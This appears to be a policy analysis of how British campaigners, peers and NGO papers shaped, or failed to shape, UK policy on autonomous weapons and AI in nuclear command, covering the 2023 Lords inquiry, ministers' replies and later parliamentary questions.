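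The Ministry of Defence already has rules on AI. In October 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard was asked about testing and accountability for private contractors. He replied that, under the ministry's policy on dependable AI, bought-in systems must meet the same standards as the ministry's own (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2025). Each major part of the ministry has also appointed a senior officer responsible for AI ethics, according to the UK Defence Journal. The weakness is that the ministry is checking itself and could change the rules without asking Parliament.

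Ministers may also be becoming more willing to remove human approval. The government says it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, but in 2026 Al Carns, the armed forces minister, suggested that exceptional circumstances might justify taking people out of targeting decisions, according to Barrientos in *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention*.

### The UN conference of November 2026

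The campaigners had hoped for a treaty by the end of 2026, the deadline UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed in 2023. Their best opportunity was a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva that November. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few governments can block or weaken almost any proposal.

Governments agreed on 21 November to continue negotiating but did not decide whether any future rules would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Experts now have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). This result was somewhat better than the United States' proposal to spend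 five years on a non-binding agreement.

Britain had opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons for years. In February 2024 the government told the House of Lords that such a treaty would threaten British defence interests and that existing law already prohibited irresponsible uses. It has refused to define them, partly because a definition might become the basis for a ban. Drone Wars UK reported in 2025 that Britain was still resisting binding rules at the UN.

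Before the conference, Drone Wars UK complained that the larger military powers were weakening the draft and removing key parts of it, and said that "signs are not good". The conference did not produce a binding treaty, which was the campaigners' standard for success. But they did gain a drafting process to influence, after trying to get one for more than a decade.

### Could faster targeting lead to nuclear use?

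Military AI could affect nuclear risk, and the clearest official evidence of a connection concerns submarines. Under Atlantic Bastion, AI will help to detect Russian submarines by their sound. The UK government says these systems will be part of the Digital Targeting Web and will speed up targeting, including with Britain's allies. Britain has good reasons for this, such as protecting undersea cables and its own missile submarines. But if the sensors picked up a Russian submarine carrying nuclear missiles, its position could enter a network built for rapid attack. Russia keeps most of its missile submarines in defended waters near its own coast, which limits the danger for now.

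A similar problem exists on land. British troops in Estonia already use ASGARD to find targets, and the head of the army has said it cuts the time this takes from hours or days to seconds or minutes. The army is also buying ballistic missiles that will triple its reach. Russia's Iskander launchers can carry either conventional or nuclear missiles, and software that correctly identifies a launcher may be unable to distinguish which kind it is carrying. If a British commander destroyed one to stop a conventional attack, Russian leaders might conclude that Britain had begun to attack their nuclear forces.

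Some invented figures show why the number of targets matters. Suppose that each target has a 0.1% chance of being connected to the enemy's nuclear forces without the attacker realising it. If an army strikes 50 targets in a day, the chance of hitting at least one such site is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

If it strikes 1,000, the chance is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The software is no less accurate than before. The army would run the same total risk if it spread the 1,000 strikes over 20 days, but leaders on both sides would have time to notice a mistake, explain it and perhaps stop. When all the strikes come in one day, the other side may have to decide what they mean while more missiles are arriving.

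AI could also affect how Britain interprets an attack on itself. The government's plans for air and missile defence include NEXUS, a command system that uses AI to support decisions. The plans do not connect NEXUS to nuclear decisions, but a prime minister told that missiles were approaching would want to know what they were, and a conventional defence system might supply part of the answer. Members of the ethics panel warned of a similar effect in targeting, where software used well before a decision could have an "invisible" but significant influence on it.

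There is also a serious case that military AI could reduce nuclear risk. Better conventional forces might deter Russia from starting a war, and would make NATO less likely to need nuclear weapons if it were losing one. Good software could also help commanders recognise nuclear sites and avoid attacking them. Whether AI raises or lowers nuclear risk therefore depends partly on what the armed forces use it to find, and on whether anyone has time to check the results.

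### Do the campaigners make this connection?

British campaigns on autonomous weapons and military AI mostly leave nuclear risk to others. A guest article for Drone Wars UK by Matthew Croft, a postgraduate student at King's College London, comes close to the subject. He warned that a false signal, a misread sensor or a corrupted database could escalate a conflict unintentionally, but did not mention nuclear weapons. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* describes the same danger as a "flash war", in which mistaken indications of an attack lead to fighting before people can intervene. Articles by Action on Armed Violence (AOAV) are about civilians and oversight.

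Drone Wars UK and Article 36 probably keep military AI and nuclear weapons apart because the diplomacy is separate and because conventional strikes are killing civilians now. A campaigner in Geneva who raised nuclear command might also give the nuclear-armed states another reason to block an agreement. Both groups are familiar with nuclear weapons issues. Peter Burt, who researches AI for Drone Wars UK, was also a trustee of the Nuclear Education Trust in 2023, and Article 36 helped to lead the international campaign for the TPNW.

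Saltini and the policy institutes have done more to explain the connection, but they have produced nothing like Drone Wars UK's list of programmes. Tracing which British targeting systems might affect a nuclear crisis would require both kinds of work.

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover the Digital Targeting Web as long as a person approved each strike, however little time that person had.

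## What did the House of Lords inquiry of 2023 take from civil society, and what did ministers accept?

A House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 examining AI in weapons. One of its recommendations was that Britain lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). British campaigners helped to put autonomous weapons on Parliament's agenda and supplied some of the committee's ideas about them, but the nuclear recommendation seems to have come more from an academic, a UN official and the peers themselves. Ministers agreed to several requests for openness, but refused or sidestepped requests that might have restricted British weapons.

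### How the inquiry came about

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, suggested the inquiry, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). In 2018 he had chaired a Lords committee on AI that asked the government to align its definition of autonomous weapons with that of "the rest of the world", as Airforce Technology reported. Johnston (2018), in *UK Government is at risk of "stumbling into dangerous territory"*, quoted the peers' warning that ministers were otherwise heading into "a semantic haze".

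Campaigners reached Clement-Jones before the 2023 inquiry began. In September 2022, a parliamentary group he co-chaired met to discuss autonomous weapons. The speakers listed in the Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence* (2022) included Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, Taniel Yusef of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a RUSI researcher and a defence software executive. According to UNA-UK's *UK Stop Killer Robots*, the campaign also worked that year with an informal cross-party group of parliamentarians and published its own analysis of ministers' answers to the group's written questions.

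Clement-Jones had already been pressing ministers on the definition four years earlier, so the campaigners probably gave him allies and material more than the idea itself. But they had kept the subject in front of the peers most likely to take it up.

According to Computer Weekly, the Lords set up the committee on 31 January 2023. It had 13 members and was chaired by Lord Lisvane, a former Clerk of the House of Commons who belongs to no party. The other members included Lord Clement-Jones, Lord Houghton (a former head of the armed forces), the Bishop of Coventry and Lord Browne, the former Defence Secretary who chairs the European Leadership Network (ELN). Drone Wars UK complained in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) that the members came "entirely from the core of the UK's political and security establishment".

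The complaint was fair, but it left out a link to civil society. Browne, who sat on the committee and helped to write its recommendations, chaired ELN, the British NGO most active on nuclear AI. He served as a peer and did not represent ELN, and the public record does not show which sentences he argued for.

### Who gave evidence

By Drone Wars UK's count, the committee heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions. The witnesses included a retired general, computer scientists, lawyers, the strategist Sir Lawrence Freedman and an executive from Palantir. At least four had ties to British groups that work on these subjects. Yasmin Afina of Chatham House appeared in March. Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Noel Sharkey of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control appeared together in June. Yusef, by then a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study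 of Existential Risk, appeared three weeks later.

UNA-UK celebrated an earlier session as the first at which British members of Stop Killer Robots had given evidence in this forum. They seem to have made less of an impression on at least one committee member, who wrote an article for PoliticsHome that listed the witnesses as AI professionals, academics, international lawyers, retired soldiers and civil servants, and industry, but did not mention campaigners.

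Article 36 also sent *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, in which Minor (2023) told the committee that new international law on autonomous weapons was necessary. Moyes, the group's managing director, could also make his views heard as the then coordinator of the global Stop Killer Robots coalition and as a member of the Ministry of Defence's own AI Ethics Advisory Panel.

Drone Wars UK asked for more. In *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*, Burt called for a binding treaty banning weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot effectively control. He also proposed a British AI Act with no military exemption, a regulator independent of government, tighter export controls and a "digital Hippocratic oath" for computer scientists. He predicted that the government would not favour any of these.

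Burt's best evidence came from air defence. He listed five cases in which automated or partly automated systems had helped to shoot down airliners or friendly aircraft, and argued that the systems' operators had gone from actively controlling them to passively supervising them. He did not apply this argument to nuclear warning systems.

The committee adopted the general direction of these requests but left out the most ambitious ones. Its 36 conclusions and recommendations do not call for an AI Act, a regulator or an oath. It agreed that Britain needed a definition of autonomous weapons. Burt had wanted to follow Article 36, whose approach covers any system that applies force after a computer processes sensor data. The committee instead defined a "fully" autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention once activated.

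Academics' contributions to the final report are easier to trace than campaigners'. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford announced that the committee had cited one of its researchers, Tsvetelina van Benthem. According to a University of Birmingham record, the committee also cited a submission titled *Written evidence submitted to UK Parliament Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023). The citations show that the committee read this evidence, but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

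### Where the nuclear recommendation came from

The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee held its session on nuclear weapons on 15 June 2023. The two witnesses were James Johnson, the Aberdeen academic who wrote *AI and the Bomb*, and Christopher King, who ran the weapons of mass destruction branch of the UN's disarmament office. No NGO took part. According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), six of the 190 questions it had asked by the time it finished questioning ministers in September came from this session.

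King began with the abolitionist argument that eliminating nuclear weapons would remove any risk from combining them with AI. He then listed the dangers that remain while the weapons exist: poisoned data, opaque models, less time to decide, and attackers who use AI to hack or deceive an early-warning system. Johnson expected AI to spread into nuclear systems whether or not anyone wanted it to, because each state feared that its rivals would adopt it first. He thought the speed of AI would make it harder to calm a crisis.

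These warnings closely match the reasons the committee later gave for a ban. In *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), UK Parliament's online digest of the report, the peers accepted that AI might make NC3 more effective, but they worried about arms races, escalation, shorter decision times, hacking and corrupted training data. They added that leaders might treat a model's output as fact when it was only a statistical correlation, a point neither witness had made in the session.

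Neither witness asked for a ban on all AI in NC3. King wanted the nuclear-armed states to agree to keep humans in control of launches, and thought such an agreement would be useful even if nobody could verify it. He also hoped they would promise not to interfere with one another's NC3. Johnson suggested banning AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself and setting rules on reliability, back-up systems and human supervision. His main request to the British government was for practical guidance on using AI in NC3, which implies that some use will go ahead.

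When the Bishop of Coventry asked about a bill in the US Congress to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons, Johnson also explained the case against it. The bill's critics argued that a president might have only 15 minutes to respond to a missile from a submarine, and that AI could help to interpret the warning in that time. They also said that if a country had already given up AI in its nuclear systems, it would have nothing to offer Russia or China in exchange for similar limits. Johnson called the last point "quite reasonable and persuasive".

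On this evidence, a UN official and an academic supplied most of the argument in the nuclear passage, and the peers drew a stronger conclusion from it than either witness had. British NGOs may have contributed through other written submissions or through Afina's session, but they did not lead. ELN's review of British thinking appeared in November 2023, the month the committee finished its work, so it was too late to have had much effect. In it, Saltini noted that the committee had invited specialists in AI and NC3.

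The committee may have meant its recommendation more narrowly than it wrote it. Lisvane told Army Technology that intelligence gathered with AI might feed into political and military decisions, and that the peers were concerned about the risk of escalation from "consigning decisions to artificial intelligence". Read literally, a prohibition on AI in NC3 would cover a program that sorts radar signals, which Lisvane's explanation would allow as long as the program did not make the decision.

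### What ministers accepted

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. Ministers answered all 36 points the following February in the Ministry of Defence's *Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024).

| Subject | Request in evidence | Committee's recommendation | Ministers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in NC3 | King: agreement among nuclear-armed states on human control of launches | Lead international efforts to prohibit it | Restated an existing pledge |
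| Definition of autonomous weapons | Burt: adopt one that follows Article 36's approach | Define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused |
| International rules | Burt: a binding treaty; Minor: new international law | Agree an effective international instrument swiftly | Existing law is effective; talks should stay in Geneva |
| Human control | Burt: keep all British weapons under meaningful human control | Build it into all AI-enabled autonomous weapons | Agreed, through "context-appropriate human involvement" |
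| Independent scrutiny | Burt: a regulator that covers the armed forces | Set up an independent committee on AI procurement, with regular audits | Would consider an independent body |
| Spending on AI | – | Publish annual figures | No promise |
| Ethics panel's papers | – | Publish its terms, members, agendas and minutes, and an annual report | Agreed to publish terms, members and minutes |

Ministers did not say whether they agreed with the nuclear recommendation. They repeated their pledge to maintain human political control of British nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and said they were encouraging other nuclear states to promise the same. Elsewhere in the document they did write that they agreed or disagreed, so the omission looks deliberate.

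The pledge does not address the committee's worries about hacking and corrupted data, which could mislead even a prime minister in full control of the weapons. Ministers could have accepted the ban as Lisvane explained it, since they had already promised that humans would make the decision. Accepting the ban as written might have required them to remove software, or to reveal that there was none.

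Ministers gave a better reason for not promising annual figures on AI spending. They wrote that AI is usually one component of a larger system, and that separating its cost would be like putting a value on the AI in a smartphone. The ministry was looking for ways to give "a better picture" in the medium term. The difficulty is real, but the ministry could have published a rough estimate and explained its method. It is also odd for a department to call AI transformative and be unable to say roughly what it spends on it.

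Ministers adopted some of the campaigners' language in their reply. They promised "meaningful human control", Article 36's phrase, but said they would exercise it through the ministry's own "context-appropriate human involvement". This left the ministry with the discretion that Article 36 had wanted to limit.

### Why ministers refused a definition

Ministers were much blunter about the definition of autonomous weapons. They wrote that people in the debate had "a strong tendency" to treat any official definition as the starting point for a new treaty that would ban some systems. This would threaten British defence interests "at the worst possible time", given Russia's war in Ukraine. They added that they did not suspect the committee of intending this.

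In its evidence to the inquiry, the ministry had said that a narrow definition could soon go out of date and might hinder international talks. By February 2024, its main worry was instead that a definition might make it easier to negotiate a ban.

Ministers were right about what campaigners wanted, since Burt had asked for a definition and a treaty in the same submission. Campaigning therefore had the opposite effect on policy from the one intended, because it made ministers wary of adopting a definition, which they might otherwise have treated as routine. It is hard to say how much of this wariness British groups caused, because ministers did not name anyone and Burt counted 87 governments that also supported a binding agreement.

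Refusing to define autonomous weapons makes little sense as a way of preventing a treaty. King had told the committee that the NPT does not define nuclear weapons and that this had not affected its enforcement. The TPNW does not define them either. Governments that want to ban autonomous weapons can negotiate without waiting for Britain to define them. King also advised against a rigid national definition, because it might later make it harder for a country to join a treaty. If he was right, a definition that suited ministers would have helped them avoid a treaty more than having none.

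Ministers had a stronger objection to the wording of the committee's definition, which classified a weapon by what it could do, regardless of the limits its users placed on it. A ship's gun that could fire by itself might count as fully autonomous even if the crew always kept it in manual mode, and a treaty with the same wording might ban it. But a definition does not have to lead to a ban, since Britain could have defined these weapons and listed the uses it considered lawful.

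Ministers say they do not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, but they have refused to say what would count as one. If an MP asks whether a particular drone is fully autonomous, the ministry can answer no without giving anyone a way to check.

### How campaigners and peers responded

Drone Wars UK called the committee's report "hardly radical" but thought it contained useful recommendations. It titled its article on the government's reply *Proceed in Harmony*, since ministers had claimed that the committee's message "mirrors" the ministry's own approach. Ministers probably did not find the report very threatening if they could describe its criticism this way.

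The campaigners saw a more immediate use for the inquiry in putting pressure on ministers over the UN. Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems* called Britain's position on a General Assembly proposal the most urgent question for the government. That autumn Britain voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and Drone Wars UK suggested that the inquiry might have influenced the vote. It may have, since ministers had recently faced the committee's questions. But the United States also voted for the resolution, and Britain seldom needs persuading to vote with Washington.

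The House of Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024. In his opening speech, Lisvane set out the arguments for and against AI in NC3. Lord Holmes wanted ministers to go further and said in his speech, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, that it was "time to legislate" on AI in general and on autonomous weapons above all.

Another peer who had served on the committee, speaking for himself, was unimpressed by many of its witnesses. He called some of them "technical doom-mongers" and said that others seemed to earn their living by turning a practical problem of managing battles into an ethical one, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). He did not name them, but his remarks are a reason not to assume that the committee recommended a definition or a treaty because campaigners had won its members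 over.

The Earl of Minto replied for the Ministry of Defence. He repeated the nuclear pledge and said that a swift treaty on autonomous weapons would be "a gift to our adversaries", as Parallel Parliament recorded. He argued that Britain would obey a treaty while Russia and others ignored it. Burt had tried to answer this objection a year earlier, noting that China and Iran were among the governments that supported a binding agreement. But governments risk little by supporting a treaty in principle, and Russia was not on Burt's list.

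### What the ministry delivered

Some of the promises led to results. Ministers said in their reply that the ministry would publish rules called *Dependable AI in Defence* in early 2024, but it published them that November. The rules set out who is responsible for checking AI in the armed forces, and a minister has since cited them in Parliament. The committee deserves little credit for the rules, because the ministry was already writing them when ministers replied.

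The ministry set up its AI ethics panel in 2021, chaired by its second most senior civil servant. The panel had met six times by the time of the inquiry. One of its members told the peers that "More should be done", according to Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee*. The committee agreed, and said it had not found the transparency and challenge that the ministry described as central to its approach. It wanted the panel to look at weapons and armed conflict immediately. Ministers replied that the panel's terms of reference already covered both.

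The ministry began to publish the minutes of the panel, which met rarely, but replaced the panel in 2026. The committee was only partly responsible for the publication, since ministers said they had begun work on transparency before they replied to the committee.

The ministry's Defence Investment Plan gives no total for AI spending, so Parliament still cannot make the comparison with other countries that the committee asked for in 2023.

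Individual peers have continued to press ministers on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 Baroness Helic, a Conservative, asked what the government was doing to build international controls and compared the arrival of these weapons with that of nuclear arms, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment, peer warns* (2026). But the Lords had created the committee for a single inquiry, and it ceased to exist once it had reported. According to its report on the UK Parliament website, the Commons Defence Committee decided not to duplicate the Lords' work when it later studied military AI, and concentrated on Britain's ability to develop and use the technology. No committee was then responsible for asking ministers why they had never given a direct answer on AI in NC3.

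## Can a single NGO paper be traced to a minister's answer?

After the Lords committee on AI in weapons reported and dissolved, individual peers and MPs had to ask about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Usually nobody can tell what prompted a particular question, but in one case the peer who asked it has said which NGO paper he had been reading.

### Nine days in February 2025

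On 11 February 2025 the European Leadership Network (ELN) published Saltini's brief on AI in nuclear decision-making. The same day, Lord West of Spithead, a Labour peer who led the Royal Navy from 2002 to 2006, tabled a written question to the Ministry of Defence. He asked what work was under way to integrate AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and who was doing it. He also asked whether ministers had commissioned research "to identify and manage high-risk AI applications", according to Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records.

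That last phrase appears word for word in ELN's summary of the brief. It is one of three recommendations there, all meant for the European Union, and West turned it into a question for British ministers. He later told Pashby, writing for the Canary, that the brief had inspired him. His statement, the shared wording and the matching date make the link between paper and question about as secure as such links get. It isn't clear how the brief reached West so quickly. He may have read it within hours, or someone may have sent him an advance copy.

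West was worried about nuclear accidents before the brief. In November 2021 he told the Lords that "an accidental thermonuclear war" was a greater risk to human survival than global warming, a remark quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2022). The brief seems to have turned this long-standing fear into a specific question about AI. West also told Pashby that this was the first time he had seen people "really addressing" the issue, yet both ELN and a Lords committee had published on AI in NC3 at the end of 2023. If West, a former head of the navy, had missed or forgotten both publications, the earlier work had not reached a wide audience.

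Lord Coaker, the defence minister in the Lords, answered on 20 February. He wrote that only the Prime Minister could authorise the use of British nuclear weapons, and that by long-standing policy ministers did not discuss the details of nuclear command. He added that research into the risks of AI "in sensitive applications" was under way, and that human political control of the weapons would continue "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

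Baroness Goldie, a Conservative defence minister, had already made the pledge in the same terms in March 2023. She had said nothing like the sentence about research, which directly answered the part of the question that West had taken from ELN. So the brief's visible result is one vague sentence. Coaker did not say who was doing the research or whether any of it concerned nuclear weapons. The ministry had presumably begun it before the brief came out, since nine days is very little time to commission anything.

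West said the answer had not convinced him that ministers were "looking at this very carefully". He had no objection to AI in general and accepted that the details would be secret, but he wanted to know who was responsible for monitoring its use and setting the rules. Saltini said the answer did not deal with the core problem. She pointed out that some nuclear-armed states had made no commitment to human oversight, and that nobody could easily verify the promises of those that had. Sophie Bolt of CND found the answer "not particularly reassuring".

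The UK Defence Journal also reported Coaker's answer, but did not mention ELN. Without Pashby's interview, West's question would look like his own idea, and the borrowed phrase would be the only sign of ELN's influence. Other NGO papers may well have prompted questions that nobody has traced to them because no journalist asked.

### The later answers

Ministers have answered at least two more written questions on the subject. In May 2025 James Cartlidge, a Conservative MP, asked whether the Ministry of Defence had used AI to support routine operations or policy "in relation to nuclear capability". In February 2026 an MP asked about safeguards on AI in the submarine force's systems. Luke Pollard answered both for the ministry.

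| Answer | Subject of the question | Research | Human political control maintained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldie, 6 March 2023 (spoken) | AI and human override | Not mentioned | "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems" |
| Coaker, 20 February 2025 | AI in NC3 | Into risks of AI "in sensitive applications" | Same words as Goldie |
| Pollard, 14 May 2025 | AI in nuclear operations and policy | Into risks of applying AI "for sensitive defence affairs" | "Regardless of any potential application" of AI in those systems |
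| Pollard, 2 March 2026 | Safeguards in the submarine force | Same words as May 2025 | Same words as May 2025 |

The change from "any use" to "any potential application" makes AI's presence sound slightly more hypothetical. West had remarked that the older phrase "gives a huge potential to all sorts of things". Someone in the ministry may have agreed and changed it, but the new wording could equally be a drafter's arbitrary choice. In the May 2025 answer, Pollard also left out the statement that only the Prime Minister can authorise nuclear use. He added that routine nuclear operations met "the highest standards and controls", and he gave a different reason for not saying more, which was that details would harm the effectiveness of the armed forces.

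The March 2026 answer is identical to the one from May 2025. The MP had asked what steps ministers were taking on safeguards in the continuous at-sea deterrent, but Pollard's answer does not mention submarines. The research that Coaker described as under way in February 2025 was still under way more than a year later, and Pollard reported no findings from it.

No source credits an NGO with either question, and Cartlidge's arose from an earlier parliamentary exchange. On 1 April 2025 an MP asked whether the ministry had been using AI to answer written parliamentary questions. Pollard replied that ministers signed off every answer, and that the ministry was exploring AI for "routine business operations and policy work", according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2025). Two questions on 7 May followed up on that wording. One was about operations in general, and the other, which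 the UK Defence Journal's *MoD clarifies AI use in nuclear operations* attributes to Cartlidge, was about nuclear weapons.

Cartlidge also knew the subject from his time as minister for defence procurement, when he gave evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee in September 2023.

In his reply to the general question that May, Pollard cited *Dependable AI*, the ministry's published rules for military AI, according to Parallel Parliament. He cited no rules in his reply to the nuclear question that month. The rules may still apply to nuclear systems, but an MP could not learn that from what Pollard wrote.

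### The "failsafe" question

Goldie gave her 2023 pledge during an exchange that began with a different NGO idea, the failsafe review, in which a country examines its own nuclear systems. The United States had conducted one in the early 1990s, with strong support from Sam Nunn, then chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Nunn later became co-chair of NTI, an American non-profit, and from early 2020 he and fellow co-chair Ernest Moniz pressed Washington to hold another. Congress required one by law, and the Biden administration announced in October 2022 that it would go ahead, according to NTI's *Failsafe Review* (2022).

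On 6 March 2023 Lord Browne of Ladyton, NTI's vice-chair, asked in the Lords whether Britain would do the same. He suggested that Britain and France should each commission a review, and that the Prime Minister could raise it with President Macron that Friday. Goldie would not comment on American plans. She said Britain already had robust arrangements for checking its weapons, but would not describe them in detail. She knew where the idea had come from, because she paid tribute to Browne's knowledge, said she was aware of "the noble Lord's organisation", and noted that he had been encouraging the Americans to hold a review, according to Parallel Parliament's record.

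Seven other peers spoke. Lord Trefgarne, a Conservative, thought such sensitive matters were better discussed in private. Two raised other subjects, the strain on the submarine fleet and the threat from Iran and North Korea. Lord Kamall and Baroness Jolly, from different parties, asked whether Britain would learn from the American review or follow it.

Lord Reid, Browne's predecessor as Defence Secretary, raised AI. He said that human override had averted nuclear disaster several times and feared that increasingly complex and autonomous systems were eroding it. Goldie replied with the pledge on human political control and added that Britain strongly encouraged other nuclear states to make the same pledge. Nothing connects Reid's question to an NGO, although he could ask it that afternoon only because Browne had put the subject on the order paper.

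The last peer to speak was Coaker, then in opposition. He told the House that "the US has said" a failsafe review "offers an historic opportunity to reduce the risk of nuclear use", and also quoted a sentence about the need for concrete actions. Both sentences are NTI's own recommendations, from its fact sheet of October 2022. Coaker had apparently mistaken a campaign document for American government policy, which made the idea sound more official than it was. Peers listening could not have known that he was quoting the organisation whose vice-chair had asked the original question.

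The American review finished in 2024 and Congress received a briefing on it, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. NTI has since worked with ELN and other networks to promote the idea abroad, with workshops for officials and experts from Britain, China, France, India and Pakistan. The campaign got much further in Washington than in London, partly because Congress could require the review in the annual defence act, while a question in the Lords only obliges a minister to reply.

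### Lord Browne's several roles

On the day he asked about failsafe reviews, Browne held at least four relevant positions. He had been vice-chair of NTI since 2014. He chaired ELN, which he co-founded and has led since it began, according to the European Leadership Network's *Des Browne*. He sat on the board of the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, another of NTI's partners in the failsafe campaign. He had also been a member of the Lords committee on AI in weapons for five weeks.

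From 2009 to 2014 Lord Browne of Ladyton also convened a group of senior parliamentarians who favoured multilateral nuclear disarmament. A UK Parliament declaration of interests lists him as a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. TheyWorkForYou's *Lord Browne of Ladyton* lists two terms on the joint committee on national security strategy, the second ending in May 2025. Parallel Parliament's *President Trump* (2025) records him telling the Lords in November 2025 that he was a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) as well as its vice-chair.

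NTI also paid for Lord Browne's flights and accommodation for the Munich Security Conference in 2024 and 2025, and ELN did the same for a meeting of its younger members in Vienna, according to Consolidate's *Lord Browne of Ladyton*, which compiles his registered interests. In 2019 an American foundation paid for him to attend a workshop in Brussels on cyber security and command and control, which Chatham House had helped to organise.

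Peers may hold such posts if they register them, and Browne registered his. When he asked about failsafe reviews, he referred the House to his entry in the register but did not name NTI aloud, as he did in later debates.

He is the most striking example of an NGO figure in Parliament. Another such figure is Lord Rees of the Cambridge centre, who sits in the Lords as an independent.

### The Elders come to the Lords

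Four of the Elders spoke at the October 2025 meeting in the House of Lords with ELN and BASIC: Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, Mary Robinson of Ireland, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico. Baroness Miller of Chilthorne Domer, a Liberal Democrat peer, was on the platform, and ELN and BASIC each provided a speaker.

The speakers discussed AI only briefly and concentrated on older questions, according to BASIC's *Elders Warn the House of Lords the World is Sleepwalking*. Robinson warned that putting AI into nuclear command "threatens to undermine human control of nuclear weapons", and called for serious dialogue between nuclear states. Zedillo wanted every nuclear state to promise not to use the weapons first, and proposed a limit of 500 warheads each for the United States, Russia and China. He also wanted to take about 2,000 weapons off high alert, which would reduce the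 harm a false alarm could do, whether or not AI had caused it. Clark asked Britain to speak up for disarmament before the 2026 NPT conference. Browne, speaking from the floor, again called for failsafe measures.

The Elders give AI far more prominence in the *Humanity Threshold Declaration*, a statement about AI and nuclear weapons on their website. It asks states to extend decision time, abandon plans to launch on warning and prevent cyber attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

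In December, about six weeks after the meeting, Miller asked ministers about their priorities for the NPT conference, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference 2026* (2025). No source says that the organisers prompted her question. Parallel Parliament's *Strategic Defence Review 2025 Debate* (2025) shows that she had already asked ministers in July what they would do at the conference, so the organisers probably invited her because she was interested.

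### Attention, and the lack of a changed decision

West's case shows that a paper got a legislator's attention and that a minister then had to answer in writing. If ELN had published nothing, West would almost certainly not have asked that question on that day, and Coaker would not have mentioned the research in his reply.

Other MPs can use a written statement to ask who is doing the research, what it covers and when it will finish. A minister who has promised human political control in writing would also find it embarrassing to abandon the promise. But none of this shows that the ministry bought, rejected or redesigned any software because of what Saltini wrote. Showing that would require internal advice that drew on the brief, or a new safeguard that ministers announced and credited to the brief.

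Secrecy makes the lack of evidence hard to interpret. An official might have read the brief, agreed with it and quietly changed a requirement, and the public answer would probably have looked the same. Critics therefore can't rule out such a change, although NGOs would need evidence to claim it.

### Is a small circle talking to itself?

Much of the parliamentary activity can be traced to Browne, so the endorsements are not independent. He helped to run the American organisation that devised the failsafe campaign and the British one that promoted it in Europe, and he then asked ministers about it. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* lists a 2023 joint statement supporting the idea, signed by Browne, Nunn and Moniz. Miller, who shared the Elders' platform, had cited an address by Browne at the Royal Society in her July speech.

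Yet the circle did reach some people outside it. Reid, Kamall and Jolly took up Browne's question from three different parts of the House. West, who belonged to the same party as ELN's chair, still found Saltini's subject new in 2025, which does not suggest a closely coordinated group. An NGO without allies in Parliament might have waited years for any minister to discuss failsafe reviews on the record.

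An exchange in Browne's last month in the Lords showed the limits of friendship. On 2 February 2026 John Grady, a Labour MP, paid tribute to Browne's work against the spread of nuclear weapons and asked whether Britain was talking to China about nuclear risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *China and Japan Debate* (2026). Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, also praised Browne and confirmed that his own discussions with China had covered nuclear risk, which is more than ministers usually say.

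Two days later Browne told the Lords that ministers routinely refused to answer nuclear questions "for obvious reasons". He called Starmer's reply a welcome precedent and asked for a debate on preventing unauthorised or unintended nuclear use. Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House, promised to pass on his comments but did not promise a debate, as Parallel Parliament records. Browne retired on 23 February, according to Westminster Brief's *Retirement of a Member* (2026), and ELN lost a chair who could question ministers in person.

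## Has British policy on AI and nuclear weapons moved?

British policy has hardly moved since 2022. That summer, ministers promised to keep human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons, and Conservative and Labour ministers have since repeated the promise almost word for word. In 2025 Britain voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons.

### Two promises in one summer

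The pledge dates from June 2022 at the latest, when the Ministry of Defence included it twice in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The fuller version is in a short passage on deterrence, where the ministry also urged other nuclear states to make a similar pledge. The ministry acknowledged there that AI in "strategic systems" could undermine strategic stability, for instance by encouraging escalation at machine speed. It thought AI could also strengthen stability, since better modelling and better-informed decisions might make a miscalculation less likely.

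After explaining how AI might help, the ministry promised human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". It did not promise to keep AI away from nuclear weapons, and its wording allows for such use without confirming it.

In the same passage, the ministry promised to study how AI would affect cyber, space and nuclear affairs together. The research that Lord Coaker mentioned to Lord West in February 2025 may have come from this promise, which is another reason to doubt that the European Leadership Network's (ELN) brief prompted the research.

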